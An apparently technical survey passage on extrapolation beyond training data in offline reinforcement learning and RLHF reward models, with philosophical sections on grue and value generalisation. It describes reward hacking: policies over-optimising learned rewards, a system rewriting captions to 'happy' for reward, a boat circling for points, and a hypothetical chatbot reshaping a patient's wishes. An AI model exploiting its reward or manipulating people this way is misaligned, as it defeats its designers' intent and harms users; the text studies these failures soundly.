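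DOGE is designed to tolerate gaps in the data. Li and colleagues tested this in AntMaze by removing the data from two small areas on the route to the goal, so a policy had to cross them without examples. Three earlier algorithms did much worse than they had with the full data, while DOGE remained competitive. Both areas were close to recorded paths, so the test only supports filling small gaps.

*Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood* (Yao, Lei and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to a margin around the hull that is no wider than the hull's diameter. In the running example, the hull is the interval from 0 to 1, so the region could extend at most from −1 to 2, which excludes x = 3.

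They give two guarantees for this region. The first is Li and colleagues' bound, which stays finite because distances within the region are limited. The second is that a continuous Q-function is uniformly continuous there, so sufficiently small changes in the action cause only small changes in value. Every continuous function is uniformly continuous on any closed and bounded region, including one that contains x = 3, so this second guarantee gives no reason to prefer actions near the hull. It also doesn't specify how small a change has to be.

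Their algorithm, SQOG, treats nearby actions as if they were worth the same. During training it adds random noise η to each recorded action and includes the penalty

β · (Q(s, a + η) − Q(s, a))²,

in which only the value of the noisy action adjusts. In their experiments the noise was at most 0.5 in each component, and β = 0.5 generally worked best. In the running example, noise of up to 0.5 would pull the value at x = 1.5 towards 0.8, which counteracts the upward slope at the edge.

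Copying a neighbour's value is accurate only if the true Q-function is nearly flat over that distance. Yao and colleagues infer this flatness from the continuity of the learned network, but the true function may not be continuous. The size of the noise is therefore an assumption about the task, much like a lengthscale.

They checked the assumption on a simulated double pendulum, where they could measure true values by running the policy. In two common states, the best actions lay in a gap in the data or just beyond its edge. SQOG's estimates there were mostly close to the true values, and clearly better than those of TD3+BC, a simple algorithm that penalises the policy for departing from recorded actions. The evidence is limited to two states of one task, but few studies compare estimated values outside the data with true ones.

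All these algorithms have published scores for the same twelve locomotion datasets:

| Algorithm | Average score | Treatment of actions outside the data |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 58.2 | Keeps the policy close to recorded actions |
| DOGE | 64.1 | Limits the average distance from recorded actions |
| SQOG | 70.7 | Also copies values from recorded actions to nearby ones |
| PARS | 77.3 | Also lowers values outside the data |

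The scores come from different papers, and PARS used ten Q-networks on these tasks where SQOG used two, so the ranking is weak evidence of which treatment is best. SQOG and PARS both build on TD3+BC's penalty for departing from recorded actions, and DOGE has its distance limit, so none of the scores measures how a policy would do if it were free to maximise the extrapolated values. Yao and colleagues call learning the values of faraway actions "an open challenge".

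## Reward models of language models: smoothness in a learned feature space

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot, called the policy, to produce answers with high predicted rewards. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to where it started, much like DOGE's distance limit. This penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's answer probabilities have changed.

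### From text to a score

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The network turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of d features, h(x, y). The new layer, called the head, has one weight per feature and computes a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y).

The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′:

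P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))).

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a lead of 5 points to 99.3%. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The corrected version of Ball and colleagues' bound on Q-functions also applies to reward models. Many language models use a variant of layer normalisation that rescales their final features to a mean square of about 1. If we ignore the learned gain on each feature, no answer, however strange, can then score more than √d · ‖w‖, where d is the number of features and w is the vector of weights that turns them into a score.

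Llama-3.1-8B, the base of several open reward models, rescales its features this way and has 4,096 of them, so √d is 64. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) follows the common recipe of starting the head with random weights of variance 1/(d + 1), which gives the head a length of about 1. Before training, scores therefore lie between about −64 and 64. Training changes the head and the gains, so the limit for a released model depends on its final weights.

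Such a limit rules out unbounded growth but little else. Typical scores at the start of training are only about 1 in size, because a random head w is almost perpendicular to most feature vectors. An answer could score 64 times higher if its feature vector turned towards w without getting any longer. In practice, the reward model's behaviour depends on which answers have feature vectors pointing towards w.

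The head is also Lipschitz, because the scores of two answers differ by at most ‖w‖ times the distance between the answers' feature vectors. Answers with similar features therefore get similar scores, even if people would judge them differently.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for misleading directions in five open reward models. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer contained such a hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The oldest model scored long answers higher, while several newer ones scored them lower, apparently because their developers had overcorrected.

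To find the direction for hedging, the researchers subtracted the average features of direct answers from those of hedged ones and rescaled the result to a unit vector p. They then replaced h with h − (p · h)p, which removes the component of h along p before the head computes the score. The method reduced biases related to length, hedging and answer order. Preferences for flattery and for the style of particular language models were harder to remove, probably because neither corresponds to a single direction. These biases appeared on ordinary questions, so a reward model can be wrong even on familiar kinds of text.

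### The missing zero point

People usually compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a number b(x) to the scores of all answers to a prompt x doesn't change the predicted preferences, even if b(x) differs between prompts. The data therefore determine how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt, but not whether either is good.

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, so A's score has to be 1 point higher. Now suppose the model gives an unfamiliar answer C to the same prompt a default score of 0:

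| Scores of A and B | Rank of C |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | Tied with B |
| −4 and −5 | Above both |
| 101 and 100 | Below both |

All three pairs of scores fit the data equally well, so "falling back to the mean" could make C the best or the worst answer. Using the average score of all training answers as the default doesn't solve the problem, because the offsets of other prompts affect that average. The same problem arose with Bıyık and colleagues' robot when its reference trajectory and its prior mean were both at zero.

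The missing zero point also affects error bars. If one model scores A and B at 1 and 0 and another scores them at 11 and 10, both imply the same preference for A, yet the standard deviation of each answer's score across the two models is about 7. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, therefore includes a penalty on (r(x, A) + r(x, B))² for ensembles. In this example, the penalty pulls both models' scores towards 0.5 and −0.5, so 0 lies halfway between the two answers. This midpoint is only a convention, since it is the same for two terrible answers as for two excellent ones.

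*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) models an answer's quality as a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. Comparisons alone determine neither the zero point nor the scale. For example, multiplying every r and s by the same positive number leaves all preferences unchanged. The paper therefore adds information about absolute quality from another dataset, where each answer has two yes-or-no labels for whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂.

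Let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which the standard normal distribution function equals the two probabilities of a "yes". Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and answer A exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 50%, then z₁ ≈ 1 and z₂ = 0, so r = 1 and s = 1. If the probabilities for B are 50% and 16%, then r = 0 and s = 1. The model predicts that people prefer A to B 76% of the time. Adding 10 to both scores would leave the 76% unchanged but contradict the threshold labels. A default score of 0 now means an answer has an even chance of exceeding the lower threshold.

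The formula identifies r and s only for prompts and answers covered by the data. It therefore gives a default score a meaning but does not show that the default is correct for unfamiliar answers. Fang and colleagues obtain the labels from an existing reward model or from a language model acting as a judge, and set the thresholds at quantiles of that model's scores. If the existing reward model learned only from comparisons, its offsets between prompts may carry over into the labels. Still, the method improved reward prediction and subsequent policy training on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed.

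### When a policy optimises the score

A reward model's errors affect which answer a policy prefers when they change the differences between answers' scores, but not when they add the same number to every answer's score for a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists typical results of training too hard against a reward model, including repeated text, sudden changes of language and excessive special characters. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

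In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton systematically studied how true performance eventually declines as a policy keeps maximising a learned reward. They measured distance as the KL divergence from the starting policy, which isn't the same as distance from the reward model's training data, because a policy can change a lot and still write answers of a kind the reward model has seen.

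Ordinary validation doesn't reliably show which reward models will fail. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes training several 44-million-parameter reward models. The one with the highest validation loss did not suffer from over-optimisation, while others with lower losses did.

One explanation is that the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that training then finds the best approximation for the starting policy's answers, and that this approximation stops being the best as the policy changes. More comparisons of the starting policy's answers don't fix this.

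Suppose the true reward is 2x − x², which peaks at x = 1, and the reward model can only represent straight lines. With unlimited examples spread evenly between 0 and 1, the line with the smallest squared error is x + 1/6. At x = 2 it predicts 2.17, although the true reward is 0. With examples spread evenly between 0 and 2, the best line is flat, so the policy can no longer raise its predicted reward by increasing x.

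*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also recommends collecting comparisons closer to the policy's current answers. One term in its error bound depends on the reward model's training error and on a coverage coefficient, which measures the mismatch between the training data and the policy's answers. The coefficient compares whole distributions, so it doesn't identify which individual answers have unreliable scores.

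### Which error bars widen far from the data

If a reward model produced an uncertainty estimate with each score, a developer could subtract a multiple of that estimate from the score, as pessimistic offline methods do. But uncertainty can come from a lack of relevant data or from disagreement among annotators. Annotators can disagree strongly even on questions similar to those in the training data, and more data won't remove that disagreement.

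A Bayesian linear head responds to missing data by design. It keeps the network's features fixed and treats the head's weights as uncertain. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty of a single score is

u(x, y) = √(hᵀH⁻¹h), with H = λI + Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)(h⁺ − h⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over all training pairs, h⁺ and h⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers, and λ sets how strongly the prior pulls the weights towards zero.

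Suppose there are three features, for topic, detail and flattery, and λ = 1. In each of 100 training pairs, the two answers differ only in detail, by 1. For two new answers that differ only in detail, by 5, the uncertainty about the difference in their scores is 5/√101, or about 0.5. If they differ by 5 in flattery instead, the uncertainty is 5. It grows with distance in both cases, but about ten times faster for flattery, which did not differ within any training pair.

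The topic feature is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared, and the training data don't determine its weight. A topic value of 3 still adds substantial uncertainty to each individual score. *RewardUQ* derives its preference intervals from the intervals for individual scores, which makes them wider than the uncertainty about the difference between the scores justifies. Applying the formula to h(x, y) − h(x, y′) would be more precise for a comparison.

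A Laplace approximation on low-rank adapters extends the idea to more weights. Adapters are small trainable matrices added to a frozen network. The approximation fits a normal distribution around their trained values, so the uncertainty depends on how an answer's score responds to small changes in those weights. It can increase when the score depends on combinations of weights that the training pairs didn't constrain. *RewardUQ* doesn't test this method, but it cites work from 2024 that used it.

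Another option is to replace the linear head with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty rises towards its prior level as features move away from the training examples. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) adds such a layer to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trains it on 6,766 pairs and sends uncertain comparisons to the larger model DeepSeek-R1. The reward model predicts preferences between two answers directly, so a default of 0 means that each answer is equally likely to win.

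An ensemble consists of several reward models, and the standard deviation of their scores serves as a measure of uncertainty. The models may not disagree about unfamiliar answers, since they may share a pretrained network and make the same mistake. *RewardUQ*'s ensemble of 20 small heads can include a penalty for moving away from each head's own random starting weights, which encourages disagreement where the data are uninformative. Dropout takes less compute. It switches off random features and measures how much the score changes.

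Other designs train the network to output an uncertainty. Fang and colleagues calculate the variance with a second linear head. This head also extrapolates on unfamiliar answers, so it gives them a high variance only if their features happen to lie in a direction it has learned to associate with disagreement.

Hong, Tang and Wang train a model to output a preference and a confidence in it. They prove that the confidence that minimises the training loss is finite. With their uniform prior and a regularisation weight of 1, it is 2 + N, where N is the number of example comparisons in the prompt. The corresponding probability for the preferred answer is (1 + N)/(2 + N), or 94% with 16 examples. These values are the same for familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the theorem doesn't tie confidence to distance from the data. But the method can use new examples without retraining, and accuracy on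 one benchmark rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as examples were added.

Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, learn a distribution of plausible scores for each feature vector. They train on the scores of an existing reward model, after discarding the roughly 25% of pairs that it ranks differently from people. When a new score falls outside the range from −2 to 2, they replace it with a random value in that range and then search for the most plausible score. This can correct extreme scores, but the spread of the learned distribution reflects the existing model's scores, not distance from its training data.

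| Method | What the uncertainty reflects | Does it rise far from the data by construction? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | Feature directions that training pairs left undetermined | Yes |
| Laplace approximation on adapters | Weight changes that training pairs left undetermined | Yes, if the score depends on those weights |
| Gaussian-process last layer | Distance from training features | Yes, up to the prior level |
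| Ensemble | Disagreement between trained models | No |
| Dropout | Sensitivity to missing features | No |
| Mean-and-variance head | Annotator disagreement, as predicted from features | No |
| Learned confidence with example comparisons | Confidence learned during training | No |
| Energy-based model | Spread of an existing model's scores | No |

Even the methods marked "yes" measure distance in the network's own features or gradients. If the network gives a strange answer the same features as a familiar one, a Bayesian linear head or a Gaussian-process layer will assign it low uncertainty. Normalised features also limit how far an answer can be from the training data. For the Bayesian linear head, u cannot exceed ‖h‖/√λ.

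### Tests on unfamiliar answers

*RewardUQ* compares dropout, the Bayesian linear head and two kinds of ensemble, using three training datasets and networks with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It counts a prediction as confident if the reward intervals for the two answers don't overlap, and its ranking score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident errors. The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small heads on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

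The starting network mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian linear head and the ensemble of small heads, which both use fixed features, improved considerably when the network had already been trained as a reward model. Larger networks gave diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. All final tests used RewardBench and didn't sort answers by distance from the training data. The results therefore show how useful the error bars are on that benchmark, but not whether they widen farther from the training data.

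Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, used a change of dataset as their measure of distance from the training data. They trained models on general preference data and compared the models' uncertainty estimates on chat with those on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. The estimates from an ensemble of five models were about the same on every dataset. Those from their own model, which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each score, were higher on the unfamiliar datasets. The paper doesn't measure whether that model's errors increased there too.

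Their uncertainty isn't the predicted standard deviation itself but the average overlap between an answer's score distribution and those of other answers. For two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the overlap is

√(2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(s₁² + s₂²))).

If both standard deviations are 1, the overlap is 1 for equal means but 0.14 for means 4 points apart. An answer with an unusually high score can therefore appear less uncertain than an ordinary one, which is dangerous if the score is wrong. During policy training, the researchers compared each answer with the policy's own recent answers, so the measure didn't track distance from the reward model's training data.

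The method still worked well in their experiment, in which another language model judged the answers. With a standard reward model, the policy's win rate against GPT-4o peaked at 49.1% after 640 training steps. With ensembles it peaked at 47.0% to 50.3% after 896 steps, and with the new method at 54.7% after 960. Ensembles also didn't help in Lochab and Zhang's tests, where their average win rates were 41.1% to 41.9%, compared with 42.7% for a single model and 46.0% for the energy-based one.

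Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test of distance in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They first trained three versions of a policy with Direct Preference Optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The setting β controlled how close each version stayed to the original model. They then trained each version against an ensemble of three reward models. They measured distance by the angle between an answer's features and the average features of a sample of the reward models' training data.

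The version with the highest β gave answers closest to that average, but the ensemble disagreed about them most. The standard deviation of the ensemble's scores averaged 2.09, compared with 1.80 for the lowest β. However, closeness to the average is a poor measure of closeness to the data, because an answer can be near the average and still far from every individual example, just as the centre of a ring is far from every point on it.

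With only three versions, the results would fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The evidence that a higher β also leads to more reward exploitation is weaker still. To measure exploitation, the paper divides the learned reward and the true accuracy by their starting values and subtracts one ratio from the other. In one run the difference reached about −3 million, which suggests that a starting value was almost zero. Dividing by a learned reward is questionable in any case, because comparisons don't determine its zero point.

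*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation from the reference answers as larger in directions where those answers vary little. The researchers calculated it on 15 datasets and used GPT-4 to identify answers that exploited the reward model. But their reference answers came from the policy before reinforcement learning, so the distance measures how far the policy has moved, not how far its answers are from the comparisons that trained the reward model.

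## The same data in different descriptions: why smoothness needs a choice of features

Two neural networks can place the same pair of answers close together or far apart, depending on the features they have learned. The same problem arises with a single number. Suppose a reward depends on an amount x, and two noiseless examples show a reward of 0 at 1 unit and 1 at 10 units. A straight line in x predicts a reward of 111 at 1,000 units. A straight line in the base-10 logarithm of x, which counts factors of ten, predicts 3. Both functions fit the data perfectly, and both are smooth. Straight lines in other features give other answers:

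| Feature | Prediction at 5 units | Prediction at 1,000 units | Distance from 10 to 1,000 units, compared with the distance from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.24 | 10,101 | 10,100 times as long |
| x | 0.44 | 111 | 110 times as long |
| log x | 0.70 | 3 | Twice as long |
| 1/x | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.11 times as long |

Between the two examples, every prediction stays between 0 and 1. At 1,000 units, the highest prediction is about 9,000 times the lowest.

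Whether 1,000 units is far from the data also depends on the feature. With the smallest Lipschitz constant that fits, the Lipschitz interval at 1,000 units runs from −109 to 111 when distance is measured in x, but only from 0.89 to 1.11 when it is measured in 1/x. A Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel, a prior mean of 0 and a lengthscale of 1 predicts 0 there using x and 1.06 using 1/x. The choice of feature can also change which example is nearest, since 4 units is closer to 1 than to 10 in x, but closer to 10 in log x.

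Asadi and colleagues make this dependence explicit by writing the Lipschitz constant with two subscripts, one for the distance between inputs and one for the distance between outputs. They also show how much the choice of distance matters when comparing probability distributions. Suppose the true dynamics move a state up or down by 1 at random, while a learned model moves it up or down by 1.01. The Wasserstein distance between the two predictions is 0.01. The total variation distance, which measures only how much the distributions overlap, is 1, its maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite.

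Any function, including a reward, is a straight line in some feature, because the function itself can be the feature. The reward then rises by 1 per unit of the feature, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Assuming that a reward is smooth therefore rules out nothing until someone chooses the features.

### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this problem for everyday predictions in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Given a future time T, an object is "grue" if someone examines it before T and it is green, or if nobody examines it before T and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we expect the pattern "all emeralds are green" to continue, we would predict that an emerald first examined after T will be green, but if we expect "all emeralds are grue" to continue, we would predict that it will be blue.

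Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition does so depends on which words we start with. He defined "bleen" as blue if examined before T and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before T and bleen otherwise. The colour of emeralds is therefore constant in one vocabulary and jumps at T in the other.

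Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have long used to make predictions, which he called entrenched. This favours "green", but it helps little in a situation so new that the useful concepts have no history.

W. V. Quine argued in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that people are born with a sense of which things are similar, and that evolution shaped it because creatures that generalised badly tended to die. Science then refines it. Its evolutionary origin is a good reason to trust this sense for colours and predators, but a weaker reason to trust it in situations our ancestors never met.

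Frank Jackson's *Grue* (1975) replies that the emeralds examined so far would still have been green if nobody had examined them, but they would not have been grue. A property that the examples have only because someone examined them is a poor basis for predicting unexamined cases. This works well for emeralds, but it doesn't settle the case of the robot that learned to keep coffee away from a laptop, because the laptop would have been both a laptop and sensitive to water even if nobody had used it in a demonstration.

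Another reply is to prefer the hypothesis with the shortest description. Description length depends on the language, but changing languages alters it by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That amount hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but it can decide the prediction when there are only two examples.

Peter Gärdenfors (1990) came closest to a smoothness assumption when he proposed that natural properties are convex regions in a space of perceptual dimensions such as hue, a condition that excludes "grue". But he takes these dimensions from human perception, and convexity is undefined until they are chosen.

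All of these replies add something to the examples, whether a history, a sense of similarity, causal knowledge, a language or a set of dimensions. Rocha and colleagues argue that neural networks also rely on something beyond the examples. The architecture, starting weights and stopping rule select one of the many functions that fit the training data. When a network does seem to extrapolate well, they write, a person has often supplied knowledge by encoding the inputs in a helpful way.

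### When a value's usual features come apart

People's values also come from a limited range of situations. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained his approach to this problem on the AXRP podcast, in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). He uses "model splintering" for what happens when the features or concepts behind a goal break down in a new setting, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the goal to that setting.

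Some concepts have one clear successor, as when a car in a new colour is still a car, but others have several. The everyday idea of temperature split into a physical quantity that relates energy to entropy and the feeling of being hot or cold. Armstrong wants a system to notice when its goal splits in this way and to produce several candidates for what its reward could now mean.

In one of Armstrong's examples, photographs of smiling people have the caption "happy" and photographs of unsmiling people have the caption "sad". A system trained on them can rely on the face or the caption. If it later gains the ability to change captions, the caption may no longer match the face, and the system could earn a high reward by writing "happy" under unhappy faces. This continues the learned reward smoothly if the feature is the caption. In July 2022 Armstrong announced a benchmark for image classifiers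 based on this kind of ambiguity.

He thinks a default continuation is not enough because the unintended goal often fits the training data best. If a system learns from videos of happy people, "produce such videos" fits the data perfectly, while "make people happy" fits slightly less well. Armstrong et al. (2023) add that a system tends to select the simplest goal that fits the data, even if nobody intended it.

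*Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) gives a further reason to treat values separately from facts. Scientists could drop the idea of a vital force when it stopped being useful for prediction, but a system told to prevent suffering can't drop "suffering" just because another concept predicts better. A system exploring a game may also learn that driving a boat in circles earns the most points, but not that the designers wanted something else. Armstrong divides the task of generalising values into recognising that a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters to values, working out which features to use, and reaching a decision that the system then criticises and improves.

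Unlabelled examples can provide some information about which features to use. Suppose each image shows one handwritten digit above another, and only two kinds are labelled, zero above zero and one above one. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but hundreds of smaller features, such as the upper left curve of one zero, would also sort the labelled images correctly. Unlabelled images of a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can differ, which makes these two features the candidates worth distinguishing. The unlabelled images don't show which of the two the labels refer to.

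When several candidate values remain, Armstrong suggests combining them so that each has diminishing returns, for instance by adding their logarithms. Suppose a unit of effort yields either 1 unit of one value or 1.1 units of another. Maximising the plain sum puts all the effort into the second value, while maximising the sum of logarithms divides the effort equally. He calls this combination a placeholder for a fuller method.

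Daniel Filan, the interviewer, raised an objection that resembles "grue". Suppose someone has always wanted a high bank balance. The same data fit someone who wants a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one afterwards. Past that length, the two candidates are opposites, so no compromise improves the outcome under both. Armstrong agreed that his combination fails for directly opposed values. He would ignore such reversals unless there is evidence for them, such as the person mentioning a plan to withdraw the money.

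This is a sensible rule for blockchain length, but Filan's other example is harder. In a world where everyone's consciousness had been switched off, almost every value would change. If all the training examples involved conscious people, consciousness and blockchain length would be equally useless for explaining the labels. Armstrong replied that humans can easily tell which feature is relevant. That is probably true here, but the system lacks that judgement and has to get it from somewhere.

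Another objection is that splintering combines two different problems. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs may fail on a white cat even though its concepts haven't changed. Armstrong regards a new combination of familiar features and a complete change of world model as two ends of one continuum. That makes the theory broad, but it doesn't show that the same method works at both ends.

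The main experiment since then used CoinRun, a simple platform game. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so ordinary agents learned to run right and ignored the coin when it was moved. Armstrong et al. report that their agent, ACE, solved this problem without any new information about rewards. This shows that a system can sometimes recover the intended goal from ambiguous training, but it is much weaker evidence about human values, because CoinRun has two obvious candidate goals and the designers know which one they meant.

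Armstrong himself warns in a 2026 post that a model can pass such benchmarks because it has seen enough similar data, without generalising in the sense he wants. He also claims that current language models lack the human ability to generalise and probably won't acquire it, though his programme doesn't depend on this. The post sets out a research plan, and he describes its central assumption, that all these problems are one problem, as a judgement call.

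### Values with sharp edges

Some values should change abruptly. A single word in a conversation may be the only difference between an operation that a patient has agreed to and the same operation without consent. Suppose two such situations are 0.01 apart in the chosen features and should receive rewards of 1 and 0. A reward function that gets both right needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 100. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the Lipschitz interval is then vacuous more than 0.01 from every example, even where the reward changes slowly.

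If the true reward jumps from 0 to 1 at a point, every continuous function is wrong by at least 0.5 at or near that point. More examples can narrow the region where the error is this large, but they can't remove it.

Averaging over cases can remove an apparent discontinuity. A drug may kill a patient above a certain dose, but if that dose varies between patients, the average outcome changes gradually. If the lethal dose is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance of survival falls at a rate of at most about 4 per unit of dose. A reward that depends on the chance of survival can therefore be smooth even though survival is all or nothing. Averaging helps less with consent, because a doctor often knows exactly whether the patient said yes.

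A stronger defence of smoothness is that such edges become smooth when the data is described with better features. If we add a feature that equals 1 when the patient consented and 0 otherwise, the two operations are at least 1 apart, so a reward function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can give them rewards that differ by 1.

But the steepness remains. Asadi and colleagues prove that when one function feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the combined function is at most the product of the two constants. In the example, that product must be at least 100, so if the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of the consent feature, the function that computes this feature from the original description must have a constant of at least 100.

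Moving the steep part is still useful. A language model can learn what consent is from a vast amount of text, and people may then need only a few examples to teach a reward model that consent matters. The best case for learned features is that they add information the reward examples don't contain and can make a difficult edge easy to learn.

The consent feature can still fail in new situations. In an ordinary hospital, a signature, an understanding of the operation and freedom from pressure usually occur together. Suppose a patient signs freely and understands everything, but only after a chatbot has spent months changing what she wants. The designer needs to know whether the consent feature should be 1 or 0 in this case, and a smooth reward function that takes the feature as input can't determine that.

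An edge also causes little trouble if no real case lies near it. Armstrong said on AXRP that human rights have been fairly easy to extend partly because the division between humans and other animals is so clear, and that some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, the boundary would have been much harder to draw. He suggests that people could draw such boundaries generously or avoid creating the cases that blur them. The second option prevents the new situations from arising, so the reward function doesn't have to handle them.

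### A distance built from the task

Perhaps nobody needs to choose the features by hand, because the task itself can determine which situations are similar. Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup developed this idea in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2004). Their bisimulation metrics treat two states as close if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to similar next states. In a common version, the distance d is the solution of

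d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ · W_d(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ],

where r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s and P(s, a) is the distribution of next states. W_d is the Wasserstein distance, with d itself measuring how far probability has to move. The definition is circular, but one can solve it by starting with a distance of zero everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. Each round shrinks the remaining error by at least a factor of γ.

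Let V*(s) be the value of acting optimally from state s. Then

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t),

so the value function always has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. To see why, compute the values step by step, starting from zero. Suppose the current estimates differ by at most d(s, t) between any two states. By a standard theorem that Asadi and colleagues also use, their averages over the two distributions of next states then differ by at most W_d. Adding the difference in immediate rewards gives at most d(s, t) for each action, and taking the best action in each state can't increase the difference. The inequality therefore holds after every step and in the limit.

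A bisimulation metric avoids the failures of the general formula for the Lipschitz constant of a Q-function because it places states far apart where the value function changes quickly. In the example from Maran and colleagues with γ = 0.9, the value function is infinitely steep at zero. The states 0 and 0.01 are close as numbers, but their bisimulation distance equals the difference between their values, about 0.91.

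It also ignores irrelevant details. Two states that differ only in the length of the blockchain have a distance of zero if that length affects neither rewards nor what happens next. If switching off consciousness changes the rewards, the distance between the states with and without it is large. Both of Filan's examples therefore come out correctly, as long as the formula uses the true rewards.

That condition defeats the method for unfamiliar states. Suppose a known state s earns 0.8 at every step and always leads back to itself. An unfamiliar state u also leads back to itself, but its reward r is unknown. With γ = 0.9,

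d(s, u) = |0.8 − r| + 0.9 · d(s, u), so d(s, u) = 10 · |0.8 − r|.

If r can be anything from 0 to 1, the distance can be anything from 0 to 8, and the value of u can be anything from 0 to 10, which is its full possible range. Computing the distance to u requires knowing u's reward, and a designer who knew that reward would not need to extrapolate it.

A network could estimate the distance, but its estimate for an unfamiliar state would also be an extrapolation. The designer could instead bound the unknown difference in rewards by assuming that rewards are Lipschitz in some other distance, as Asadi and colleagues do in their bound for learned dynamics. This gives a usable bound, but the designer again has to choose a distance. Bisimulation metrics are better suited to planning, where the rewards and dynamics are known and the aim is to merge states that behave alike.

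### When an exact rule replaces distance

In September 2026, Rocha and colleagues argued that distance is the wrong measure once a learner has found the exact rule behind the data. They tested this on the function sin(x² + y²), which they call a radial chirp because it oscillates faster farther from the origin. They trained on 1,200 points in a quarter circle, between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, and tested on points between 2.2 and 4 units away.

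The training data cover values of u = x² + y² from 1 to 4.84, and the sine repeats whenever u increases by 2π. A query with u = 8, for example, has the same answer as a point with u ≈ 1.72, which is within the training range. Given this repetition, the data determine the answers to 56.3% of the queries, which lie in two bands about 2.7 to 3.3 and 3.7 to 4 units from the origin.

The determined queries were on average 1.16 units from the nearest training example, compared with 0.82 for the others. An ensemble of six networks also disagreed more on the determined queries (0.78 compared with 0.57). If we pick one determined query and one other query at random, the determined one is further from the training data 69% of the time. A system that refused to answer distant queries would therefore have refused many that it could have answered exactly.

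The ranking is backwards only for a learner that has access to the rule. The ensemble's average error was 4.43 on the determined queries and 4.21 on the others, although the true function stays between −1 and 1. For a user of those networks, high uncertainty on the determined queries was correct. If anything, the uncertainty was too low, since the networks' disagreement was only about a quarter of their error.

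The 56.3% figure also depends on using only the sine's repetition. A sine wave has a mirror symmetry too, because sin(π − u) = sin(u). Adding this symmetry extends the covered range to more than a full period, so the data determine every query. A learner given the formula itself can calculate the answer anywhere. The share of determined queries therefore depends on both the data and how much of the rule we assume.

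To find the rule, the researchers searched through formulas built from a fixed list of operations. The search recovered sin(x² + y²) with an error of about 10⁻³² on the training data. When they removed the sine from the list, the best remaining formula had an error of 0.022 and still beat the other candidates by a wide statistical margin. They could tell it was wrong only from the size of its error, which is easy to notice with noiseless data. But people's ratings are noisy, so an imperfect fit to them could come from the noise or from a missing operation.

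Giving a network the right kind of unit was not enough either. Networks with sine units had training errors up to a hundred times smaller than those of ReLU networks, but their errors at unseen distances were still 1.10 to 1.31.

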